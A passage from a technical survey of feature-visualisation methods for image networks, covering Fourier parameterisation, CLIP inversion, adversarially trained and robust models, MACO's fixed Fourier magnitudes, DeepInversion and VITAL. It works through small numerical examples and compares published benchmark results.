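A row of four pixels shows why this favours low frequencies. Let each pixel be the sum of one value shared by the whole row, one shared by its half of the row, and one of its own. The gradient for a shared value is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels that use it. With a step size of 0.1, the pixels move as follows:

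| Gradient at the four pixels | Move from the row's value | Move from the halves | Move from the single pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | ±0.2 | ±0.1 | ±0.3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |

If the optimiser adjusted the pixels directly, all three patterns would move by 0.1. With shared values, the uniform pattern moves seven times as fast as the alternating one, because the opposite gradients of neighbouring pixels cancel in every shared value. Like the weights in the Fourier parameterisation, the shared values can still produce any image and change only how fast the optimiser reaches it.

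Fort and Whitaker found that the power spectrum of their images falls as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, as it does in natural photographs. They take this as evidence that the components guide the optimiser towards natural images. But the components would produce much the same spectrum on their own. A component of size $r$ can hold waves of up to about $r/2$ cycles, and it multiplies their step by $(224/r)^2$, the number of pixels that share each of its values. If every size from 1 to 224 takes part, a wave with $f$ cycles therefore moves in proportion to

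$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224} \Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx 224^2\Big(\frac{1}{2f} - \frac{1}{224}\Big)$$

Except at the highest frequencies, this is roughly proportional to $1/f$. Power is the square of amplitude, so a gradient with equal strength at all frequencies would give a power spectrum close to $1/f^2$ after just one step. The calculation is idealised, but it suggests that the spectrum mostly reflects the method and is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned.

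The better evidence is an ablation in which optimising pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models produced some structure, and adding the components then made the image coherent. The comparison has only one example per stage, judged by eye. According to Fort and Whitaker, neither the augmentations nor the components are enough alone. A full run took only 100 steps, with noise of 0.2, shifts of up to 56 pixels and 32 altered copies per step. One CLIP model was enough, though some other models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions.

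Some of the appeal of their images comes from extra prompts. For the main gallery, they added phrases about rendering and lighting with a positive weight and "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative one. The negative prompt was meant to keep the request from appearing as written text in the picture. Suppressing text improves the pictures but makes them less useful for interpretability, because written words are part of what CLIP responds to.

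### Inverting CLIP in stages

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) had already made images from CLIP by increasing the resolution in stages. The optimiser works at 64×64 pixels for 900 steps, at 128×128 for another 900, and then at 224×224. It averages over copies of the image with random geometric changes, colour changes and noise. It also penalises total variation and the sum of absolute pixel values.

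At 64 pixels, the image cannot contain more than 32 cycles in either direction, so the optimiser has to form the layout first. Each enlargement loosens this limit. In the last stage, all 150,528 colour values can change independently, and only the augmentations and penalties suppress fine noise. In Direct Ascent Synthesis, the coarse components change faster than the fine ones until the end, and the layout can still change while detail forms. The staged method needs less computation per step at first, since a 64-pixel image has only 12,288 values to adjust. It is unclear which method gives better images, because the two papers use different augmentations, penalties and numbers of steps.

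Kazemi and colleagues found a gender bias in images from the staged method. They made 100 images for "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98% as showing a man. Other results are harder to interpret. A safety filter flagged the images for "A beautiful landscape" as sexual or otherwise unsuitable in three separate attempts. The words closest to the prompt in CLIP's output space were harmless, such as "scenic", but the words closest to one of the finished images were mostly vulgar insults. An image can evidently match a prompt well by CLIP's measure and still lie near unrelated words, so some of the flagged content may come from the inversion itself. But the training data also matters. For prompts with celebrities' names, the number of flagged images varied considerably between CLIP models trained on different collections.

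### Adversarially trained ResNets

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. Suppose that two patterns each separate dogs from birds perfectly, but dogs lie 5 units from the boundary along the first pattern and only 0.5 along the second. An attacker who can move an image by 3 units can push a dog from 5 to 2 on the first pattern, which still indicates a dog. On the second, the attacker can push it from 0.5 to −2.5, which indicates a bird. The network therefore has to rely on the first pattern. To raise the score for "dog", activation maximisation must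 then move the image a long way along that pattern, and people are more likely to see the change.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50s in this way with $\varepsilon = 3$, for images with colour values between 0 and 1. They first showed that the activations of an ordinary ResNet-50 only weakly constrain the input image. They altered one photograph until its activations just before the classifier nearly matched those of a second photograph, yet it still looked like the original. With the adversarially trained network, they could match the activations only by changing the photograph a lot, and the result resembled the second photograph.

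They then maximised single channels of the same layer by gradient ascent on the pixels, with no penalty, random transformations or Fourier parameterisation. The search had a distance limit of 1,000, but this had no effect because two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart. For the adversarially trained network, each channel gave a recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs. The same pattern appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that activated the channel most. The ordinary network gave abstract patterns or images that hardly differed from the starting point. Even VGG-16 with random shifts and rotations gave less recognisable images than the adversarially trained network.

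Only the training differs between the two networks, so this is strong evidence that the ResNet architecture does not prevent readable images. The same contrast had already appeared in style transfer. The main limitation is that Engstrom and colleagues visualised only the layer before the classifier, where channels often correspond closely to whole classes. Most of their figures also come from networks with only nine broad classes, though they report similar results on the full ImageNet.

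Engstrom and colleagues see another advantage in using no regulariser, which is that nothing in the picture can then come from one. But adversarial training moves the assumption about images into the training, as they acknowledge in their title. It also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified 35.16% correctly and the ordinary one 0.13%.

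Other ways of making a network robust have a similar effect, according to the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020). But robustness does not make the images natural. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a classifier that could tell visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from real photographs with 99.19% accuracy. It also shows that someone with access to such a network can still manipulate it to produce misleading visualisations.

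### Robust versions of CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2023) extended the idea to CLIP in *CLIPAG*. They first examined the gradients of an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32, which looked meaningless and very blocky. They attribute the blocks to the ViT architecture, which fits the expected effect of patch borders. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image reduced the blocks and revealed some structure related to the text. This is the same operation as the noise in the ViT recipe, and it makes the averaged function more robust without retraining.

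Adversarial fine-tuning worked better. Ganz and Elad kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder to match captions with slightly altered images. They limited the changes to a distance of 1.5, or about one brightness level out of 256 for each colour value, because they wanted better gradients and feared that stronger attacks would damage what CLIP had learned.

To measure the benefit, they used CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts the curves of a drawing until CLIP matches it to a prompt. They made drawings for 100 prompts and tested how often two independent CLIP models matched a drawing to the right prompt. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

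| CLIP model guiding the drawing | Augmentation | Correct prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Correct prompt, ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2% | 1% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Augmentation and fine-tuning both helped a great deal, but augmentation helped more, and for one judge adding fine-tuning made little further difference. Drawings made of curves cannot contain much pixel noise, so their relative benefits may differ for ordinary images. When Ganz and Elad optimised pixels, they still used random augmentations with the fine-tuned model, and they started from a rough image that CLIP had selected to fit the prompt.

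Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, managed without augmentation. One of their training methods, FARE, keeps the fine-tuned encoder $\phi$ close to the original:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

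The fine-tuned encoder has to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. Croce and colleagues then tried to recover a photograph from its vector alone, starting from an almost uniform grey image. The only regulariser was a limit on the total distance from the grey image. An ordinary CLIP with a convolutional image encoder produced noise, while its fine-tuned version recovered subjects, colours and small pieces of text from a vector of 640 numbers. Generating images from text also worked, but the results were less realistic. A fine-tuned ViT from the DINO family also produced recognisable images, but they often had visible square patches, so robust training does not fully remove traces of the patch grid.

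### Whose features do the pictures show?

A picture from an adversarially trained network describes that network. Using it to explain the behaviour of an existing, ordinary network is harder to justify, because retraining changes what the network has learned. The two ResNet-50s of Engstrom and colleagues differ by 18 percentage points in accuracy, so they must classify at least 18% of the test photographs differently. Their own conclusions are unaffected because they concern robust networks.

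The retrained network may lack the patterns that would explain the original's behaviour. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that ordinary networks learn fragile patterns closely entangled with robust ones. A clear picture from a robust network could show only the robust part of such a mixture. The units of two separately trained networks are also hard to match up. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) compares pictures of the feature that best explained each network's errors on the class "water jug", which was channel 1725 in the robust network and channel 1357 in the ordinary one. The robust network's picture was clearer, but it may show a different feature.

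Fine-tuning with FARE should reduce this problem, since it starts from the original network and stays close to its output. To measure how well the models agree, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs with each model and used every model to score how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, with 1 as a perfect match. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.

| Model that made the reconstruction | Scored by ordinary CLIP | Scored by FARE-tuned CLIP | Scored by ordinary DINO |
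|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| FARE-tuned CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The fine-tuned model's readable reconstructions score 0.70 under the original CLIP, compared with 0.26 for DINO's noisy ones, so they contain much of what the original responds to. But the original CLIP's own reconstructions, which look like noise, score 0.99. The readable images therefore lack something that the original model responds to and the fine-tuned model largely does not.

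Fine-tuning with FARE also brought the convolutional CLIP closer to human judgement. On a test of which of two images is more similar to a third, its agreement with people rose from 87.2% to 90.6%. Its visualisations may look more sensible partly because its features have become more like human ones.

One could test a single unit directly by generating its picture with the fine-tuned network, running that picture through the original network, and comparing the unit's activation there with the values that real photographs produce. This test makes sense only if the unit still represents the same feature after fine-tuning. Comparing the photographs that activate it most in each network could help to check this.

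Augmentation raises a milder form of the same objection. Croce and colleagues point out that CLIP does not average over many altered views when someone uses it on a single image. But augmentation leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a researcher can run the finished picture through the network unaltered and see whether the unit responds.

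## Fixing the Fourier magnitude: MACO

Augmentation and adversarial training make fine patterns less useful to the optimiser, while MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation) limits their strength. Fel and colleagues developed it after finding that images optimised for a ViT have far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency at its average in real photographs, so the optimiser can change only the phase, which is the position of each wave.

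### Magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by a complex number $z = re^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength. The phase $\varphi$ is its position, written as an angle, with 360 degrees for a shift of one full wavelength. A row of four pixels is enough to show the difference. It has four Fourier coefficients, for waves of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles, and all of them have magnitude 4 in each of these rows:

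| Phases of the four coefficients | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| 0°, 0°, 180°, 0° | 2, 2, −2, 2 |

The first two rows contain the same bright pixel in different places. In the third, the same magnitudes produce a bright strip with one dark pixel. Phase therefore determines both where things are and what shape they have.

If we instead change a magnitude, raising that of the two-cycle wave in the first row from 4 to 8, the pixels become 5, −1, 1 and −1. The bright pixel is still there, but a ripple that alternates from pixel to pixel now covers the whole row. If the optimiser can change magnitudes freely, it can make this ripple arbitrarily strong.

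Fel and colleagues justify optimising the phase by citing psychophysics experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. The evidence is less uniform than they suggest, since one of the five papers they cite, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process" in its title. But the four-pixel example suggests why phase matters more for recognising objects, since the magnitudes alone cannot distinguish a bright spot from a dark one.

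### The algorithm

MACO first needs the average magnitudes. The computer transforms every photograph in a large set, such as ImageNet, and averages the magnitude at each frequency. It does this only once, and the result serves for any network. It then draws a random phase for every frequency and looks for the phases that maximise the activation:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r \odot e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

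where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of photographs. Each step has four parts:

1. Combine the fixed magnitudes with the current phases and invert the transform to get an image.
2. Cut out a random crop, resize it to fit the network, and add random noise of up to 0.1 to every colour value.
3. Run the result through the network and work back from the unit to the pixels, and from the pixels to the phases.
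4. Change the phases in the direction that raises the activation.

Fel and colleagues repeat this 256 times, with crops that average 25% of the image's size. They use NAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 1.0. In Adam-type optimisers, the learning rate is roughly the size of the first change to each number, so the first step can turn every phase by about one radian (57 degrees). In an image 512 pixels wide, this moves a wave of one cycle by about 81 pixels and a wave of 100 cycles by less than one pixel, but both move by the same fraction of their wavelength. In the 2017 recipe, the weights instead slow the fine waves so that the broad layout forms first.

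Weighting the Fourier frequencies still allows any image, whereas fixing their magnitudes rules out almost all images. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimise. If each colour channel has its own phases, an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 393,000 phases to optimise instead of 786,432 colour values.

MACO needs no penalty weight $\lambda$ and no frequency weights, but it still has settings for the crops and the noise, which differ between implementations. DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the manual for a TensorFlow version, gives a default of 32 crops per step, with a crop size falling from 50% to 5% of the image. The PyTorch version, Serre Lab's *Horama*, runs for 1,000 steps on an image 1,000 pixels wide and takes six crops of 20–25% at each step. Two studies that report using MACO may therefore have used quite different procedures.

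### Limits on contrast and fine detail

Parseval's theorem shows what the optimiser can no longer do. For an image with $N$ pixel values $x_p$ and Fourier magnitudes $r_k$,

$$\sum_p x_p^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k^2$$

The squared pixel values in each row of the table above add up to 16, a quarter of 4 × 4². With every $r_k$ fixed, the optimiser cannot raise the activation by increasing the overall contrast or by moving energy from coarse waves to fine ones.

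A simple unit shows what it can still do. Suppose that the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, $a = \sum_p g_p x_p$, so that the gradient is $g$ everywhere. If $G_k$ is the Fourier transform of $g$ and $\gamma_k$ is its phase, then

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k\,|G_k|\cos(\varphi_k - \gamma_k)$$

This has no upper limit when the magnitudes are free, because doubling every $r_k$ doubles any positive activation. If the magnitudes are fixed, it is largest when each phase $\varphi_k$ equals $\gamma_k$, which makes every cosine 1. High frequencies contribute little even if the gradient is very noisy, since $r_k$ is small there.

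However, the gradient still sets the phases of the fine detail that remains, whether or not they mean anything to a person. Photographs also contain a lot of fine detail. Their Fourier magnitude falls roughly in proportion to $1/f$, but the number of waves between $f$ and $2f$ cycles grows in proportion to $f^2$, so each doubling of frequency contains about the same total energy. There are eight doublings between 1 and 256 cycles. If the colour values of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2, each doubling accounts for a typical deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.07$, or 18 brightness levels out of 256. A change of eight levels is often enough for an adversarial attack. A natural spectrum therefore has more than enough fine detail for adversarial patterns, and MACO needs other ways to suppress them.

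The limit on contrast also applies only to the image as a whole. The optimiser can still concentrate contrast in one region and leave another nearly flat, so a single crop may have much more contrast than the average photograph. The inverse transform can produce colour values outside the range that a network accepts. An implementation has to clip or compress these values, which alters the magnitudes somewhat.

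### The transparency map

Because the total energy is fixed, MACO has to put detail somewhere even when the unit needs only a small object. Fel and colleagues note that visualisations often contain repeated patterns or unimportant elements, and they add a transparency map to hide the parts that mattered least. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* had already proposed semi-transparent visualisations, but its method takes extra computation. MACO gets its map almost for free. The chain rule gives

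$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

so the computer has to calculate the gradient at the pixels anyway. It only has to store it and add it up over the steps:

$$\alpha = \sum_{n} \left|\frac{\partial a(x_n)}{\partial x_n}\right|$$

The finished picture is opaque where $\alpha$ is high and fades out where it is low. Fel and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph to show which pixels affect a prediction. Their paper describes averaging the gradients, but DEEL specifies summing their absolute values, which prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling.

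The crops bias the map towards the centre of the image. If each crop is a quarter of the image's width and height and is equally likely to lie anywhere inside it, a pixel near the centre is in one crop out of nine. A pixel near a corner, one-sixteenth of the image's width from both edges, is in only one out of 144. Even if the unit is equally sensitive to both pixels, the corner pixel accumulates a sixteenth as much gradient and looks less important. The actual bias is probably stronger, because the original MACO sampled crops more often near the centre, according to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which adapts feature visualisation to start from a photograph. An object in the middle of a MACO image, surrounded by transparent borders, is therefore weak evidence that the unit prefers centred objects.

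### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two older methods on FlexiViT, a standard ViT and a ResNetV2. One was the 2017 Fourier recipe and the other optimised pixels directly, both with the ten random transformations from the original code library. For each network and method, they made 500 images, each for the logit of one ImageNet class, and measured three things:

- The plausibility score is the distance from an image to the nearest photographs of the same class, measured in a network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
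- FID compares the whole set of images with photographs from the ImageNet validation set.
- The transfer score is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class. The six judges were MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, a small ConvNeXt and DenseNet. They did not judge the images optimised as pixels.

| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Transfer, mean of six |
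|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.3 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1,866 | 247.1 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.8 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1,920 | 268.6 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.2 | 38% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1,933 | 346.4 | – |

MACO has the best score in every comparison. The transfer results are the most convincing, because all six judging networks recognised more of its images for all three visualised networks. The gap was smallest for the ViT, where MobileNet recognised 48% of the MACO images and 37% of the Fourier ones. It was largest for the ResNetV2, where VGG16 recognised 90% and 20% respectively. Much of what MACO's images contain is therefore not specific to the network that produced them.

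The improvement in FID is much smaller, at 8% for FlexiViT, 6% for the ViT and less than 2% for the ResNetV2. FID also contradicts the transfer score about which network is easiest to visualise. The ResNetV2 has by far the worst FID of the three, yet other classifiers recognise its images best. This may be partly because computing FID requires estimating how 2,048 features vary together, and 500 images are too few to do this well. Fel and colleagues consider each score insufficient on its own.

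The benchmark also left out some strong competitors. It deliberately excluded learned priors, because they would lower the FID whatever the network had learned. But *Plug-In Inversion* has no learned prior, and it had already produced images from a ViT-B/32 that other networks recognised 77.0% of the time. The two evaluations used different judges, so that figure does not show which method is better, but the Fourier recipe was not the only baseline worth including. In a later comparison by Görgün and colleagues, MACO scored much worse than their own method.

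### Crops or magnitudes?

Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. They measured the scores in a separate run, so the numbers are comparable only within this table:

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
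| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing crops and noise raises the logit from 5.05 to 11.7 but worsens the FID from 208.1 to 324.5. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a strong activation and a plausible image. The result also fits the calculation above, in which a natural spectrum leaves enough fine detail to mislead a network.

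When both methods run without augmentation, the only part of MACO left is the fixed magnitude. Its FID is then 324.5, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 312.5, while its plausibility score is slightly better, at 707.3 against 735.9. So on this network, fixing the magnitudes does little by itself. The crops account for 91 of the 116 points of FID improvement between the bare and the augmented version, although the shares might differ if the parts were removed in another order.

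Crops may help so much because they also filter out high frequencies. If 25% refers to the crop's width, a crop from a 512-pixel image is 128 pixels wide and can hold at most 64 cycles across its width. A network with 224-pixel inputs could receive up to 112 cycles, but enlarging the crop adds no detail, so there is almost nothing above 64 cycles. Patterns also have to work at many positions and several sizes, because the crops vary.

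The benchmark changed the magnitudes and the augmentations together, so it cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require running the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise. The ablation suggests that the two changes may work best together, but the Fourier method might gain just as much from the same crops. The test would be easy to run, since Serre Lab distributes both methods with the same default settings for crops and noise.

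### What an average spectrum distorts

Hardly any photograph has the average magnitudes. A clear sky has little energy except at the lowest frequencies, whereas a brick wall has strong peaks at the spacing of its bricks. Averaging removes such peaks and lowers the contrast, because energy is the square of magnitude. If two photographs have magnitudes of 2 and 6 at some frequency, the average magnitude is 4, which gives an energy of 16, but the average of their energies, 4 and 36, is 20.

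MACO has difficulty with units that respond to regular stripes. The ideal image for such a unit would put nearly all the energy into one frequency, but MACO allows that frequency only its usual small share. The optimiser can produce faint stripes under unrelated texture, or confine strong stripes to a small patch, because a patch of stripes contains a range of frequencies. In either case, a viewer may conclude that the unit responds to something less regular than it does. The same applies to units that detect artefacts, such as the blocks left by image compression. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and that it would then score worse on their benchmark.

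Taking the magnitudes from a suitable photograph did not eliminate the problem in a test described in *Feature Accentuation*. The procedure starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen unit, while penalising changes in an early layer of the network. For the MACO version, the researchers fixed the magnitudes to those of the starting photograph. The results on GoogLeNet were still slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with the weighted Fourier form, and the researchers concluded that MACO was "over-constrained" for this purpose. They judged the images by eye, after choosing the best of six penalty strengths for each method. They still considered MACO suitable for deeper networks, so the result does not show that it is worse on a ViT.

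Fixed magnitudes do not prevent repetition either, although they do rule out exact tiling. An image that repeats four times across its width has energy only at multiples of four cycles, whereas MACO spreads energy over all frequencies. But an image of several dogs' heads of different sizes, spaced irregularly, can have an ordinary spectrum. The crops encourage such copies, because the average activation is highest when every crop contains something that activates the unit. *Feature Accentuation* reports that small crops gave crisper detail but, when used alone, produced miniature versions of the feature all over the picture. Mixing small and large crops in every step reduced the problem.

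### Free coefficients on the same kinds of network

Zhu and Cangelosi optimised images in the frequency domain two years after MACO appeared, but they let the magnitudes vary. Their optimiser changed the real and imaginary parts of every Fourier coefficient for 1,000 steps on MobileNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16. They describe MACO in their review of earlier work but do not compare the two methods, so we cannot tell from their study what fixing the magnitudes adds.

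Zhu and Cangelosi's images have some of the same problems. MobileNet's contained clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, and the ViT's were diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models give more abstract images. But their four networks also differ in architecture, and they describe quite different images for Inception-v3 and ResNet50V2, which have almost the same number of parameters (23.9 and 25.6 million). Fel and colleagues also found that MACO's images were more abstract for more complex models, so fixing the magnitudes does not remove this tendency, whatever its cause.

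Fixed magnitudes should give a clear advantage against grid patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi also made adversarial examples, and the changes that fooled the ViT had a visible grid pattern, while those for the ResNet did not. They attribute the grid to the ViT's patches, but it may also have been easier to see because they allowed changes five times as large for the ViT. Free magnitudes can grow without limit at the frequencies of such a grid, but MACO keeps them at their natural level. Its random crops should weaken the grid too, as random shifts do.

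### Later uses

Researchers have mostly used MACO to illustrate directions found by other methods, such as the features of the universal SAE. Fel and colleagues published a website with images of CRAFT concepts from a ResNet50V2 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It shows each image beside crops from photographs, so viewers do not have to rely on one kind of evidence.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* tests how much MACO depends on the choice of unit. For each of 1,000 photographs, the researchers applied MACO to the six units that contributed most to the network's prediction. They measured how often the network assigned the resulting image to the class it had predicted for the photograph. With raw neurons, the rate was 92% for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a ViT. With SAE features, it was 83% for the ResNet-50 and 99% for the ViT. For a ViT from the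 DINO family, the rate rose from 8% with raw neurons to 89% with SAE features.

The image constraint was the same throughout, so a natural spectrum is not enough if the units are badly chosen. The low rates for raw neurons do not necessarily mean the pictures were unreadable, though. A ViT may spread the evidence for a class over hundreds of neurons, in which case six would not determine the class even in a perfect picture. The test also relies on the network's own classification, so an adversarial pattern could pass it as well as a recognisable object could.

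## Matching the activation statistics of real images

MACO keeps the image's frequency content natural, while DeepInversion and VITAL change the image until the activations it produces at each layer match those of photographs. They therefore penalise a texture that excites a channel far more than any photograph does, even if the image's spectrum is ordinary.

### DeepInversion

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepInversion, a method meant to recover usable training images from a network without access to its training data. It relies on batch normalisation. During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of both, so that it can process single images after training. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet therefore records how strongly each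 channel responded to the training images.

DeepInversion optimises a whole batch of images at once. To the classification loss and the usual penalties on total variation and pixel size, it adds

$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma^2_l(x) - \hat\sigma^2_l \rVert_2$$

where $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the channel means and variances of the batch at layer $l$, and the hats mark the stored values.

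The images generated from a ResNet-50 showed objects in plausible surroundings, such as a catamaran on water. VGG-11 classified 80.1% of them correctly, but only 6.7% of images made without the new term. Yin and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on 140,000 such images, using the original network's outputs as training targets. The new network classified 73.8% of real photographs correctly, compared with 77.26% for the original, so the images must contain much of what distinguishes the classes.

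The method's weakness is that the stored statistics describe all 1,000 classes together. Suppose a channel averages 10 on photographs of dogs and 0 on all others, and one photograph in ten shows a dog. The stored mean is 1, which no single photograph produces. A large, mixed batch can match it by including a few dogs, but a single image can match it only by containing faint dog features. Yin and colleagues used batches of 1,216 images. When Görgün and colleagues reduced the batch from 64 images to one, the share of ResNet-50 images that CLIP recognised fell from 29.90% to 4.73%.

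Standard ViTs don't store activation statistics from training, because they use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance for every token. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) describes methods that use attention between patches instead. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, runs the whole training set through the ViT once to obtain the means and variances.

A small sample of real images may be enough to estimate the statistics. Yin and colleagues replaced the stored statistics of a VGG-11 with statistics from 100 photographs. A second network trained on the resulting images reached 83.64% accuracy, compared with 84.44% when the images were made using the stored statistics. Using photographs defeats the method's original purpose of working without data, but this rarely matters for feature visualisation.

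### VITAL and sort matching

Some kinds of repetition also leave means and variances unchanged. Suppose a channel that detects dogs' heads has three positions. A photograph gives activations of 1, 2 and 6, and an optimised image gives 0, 4 and 5. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.67, so DeepInversion's penalty is the same for both, although the photograph has one strong response and the optimised image has two.

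Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, dealt with this problem in style transfer by sorting the activations and comparing the complete lists. VITAL applies the same idea to feature visualisation. For a class such as "tiger", it works as follows:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of tigers.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of every channel at about five layers.
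3. For each photograph, sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest. Average the 50 sorted lists to get one reference list per channel.
4. Shift the current image, at first random noise, by a few pixels. Run it through the network and rank the activations in each channel.
5. Give each position the reference value of the same rank as its target. Average the squared differences from the targets and add up the results over the layers.
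6. Add small penalties on total variation and pixel size, work back to the pixels, and change the image to lower the total.

With the numbers above, the reference list is 1, 2, 6. If the image's activations at positions A, B and C are 5, 0 and 4, the calculation is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation $z$ | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Rank | highest | lowest | middle |
| Target $z^r$ | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference $z - z^r$ | −1 | −1 | 2 |
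| Gradient $\tfrac{2}{3}(z - z^r)$ | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The loss is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Gradient descent strengthens the response at A and weakens the one at C, which removes the second dog's head. Ranking has no useful derivative, so the method treats the targets as constants within each step and ranks the activations again in the next.

Sorting discards position, so the reference list would be the same if the photograph's strong response had been at B instead. This is useful because tigers appear in different parts of their photographs. But VITAL also sorts each channel separately, so at any one layer an "eye" channel and a "nose" channel can both match their lists even when the eye and the nose are far apart. Only deeper channels, which respond to whole arrangements, can prevent this. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their images sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly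 for objects that can bend. The failures they list on ResNet-50 include a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and an ambulance that is hard to make out. On ViT-L/32, "scorpion" and "water snake" were not clearly visible.

In a ResNet-50, matching only the early layers reproduced colours and textures. Deeper layers added shape, but also more high-frequency noise. The layers are also weighted differently in different networks. The last block counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier ones, but only a tenth as much in ViT-L/32. These corrections are probably necessary because the typical size of activations varies between layers, and a squared error depends mostly on the largest activations, as in style transfer.

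VITAL does not need batch normalisation because it sorts activations, which every layer of any network has. It takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

### Relevance scores

A unit inside the network has no labelled set of photographs to match, so Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches of 64 pixels, enlarge them, and keep the 50 that activate the unit most, taking at most one from each photograph. These patches usually share more than the feature the unit detects. Patches for a unit that detects animals' ears, for example, may also have similar backgrounds. If VITAL matched all the activations, it would reproduce the background as well as the ear.

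To avoid this, VITAL weights the activations by relevance scores. It calculates them by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the target unit's activation and divides it among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer. In its simplest form, unit $j$ in one layer gets the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k$$

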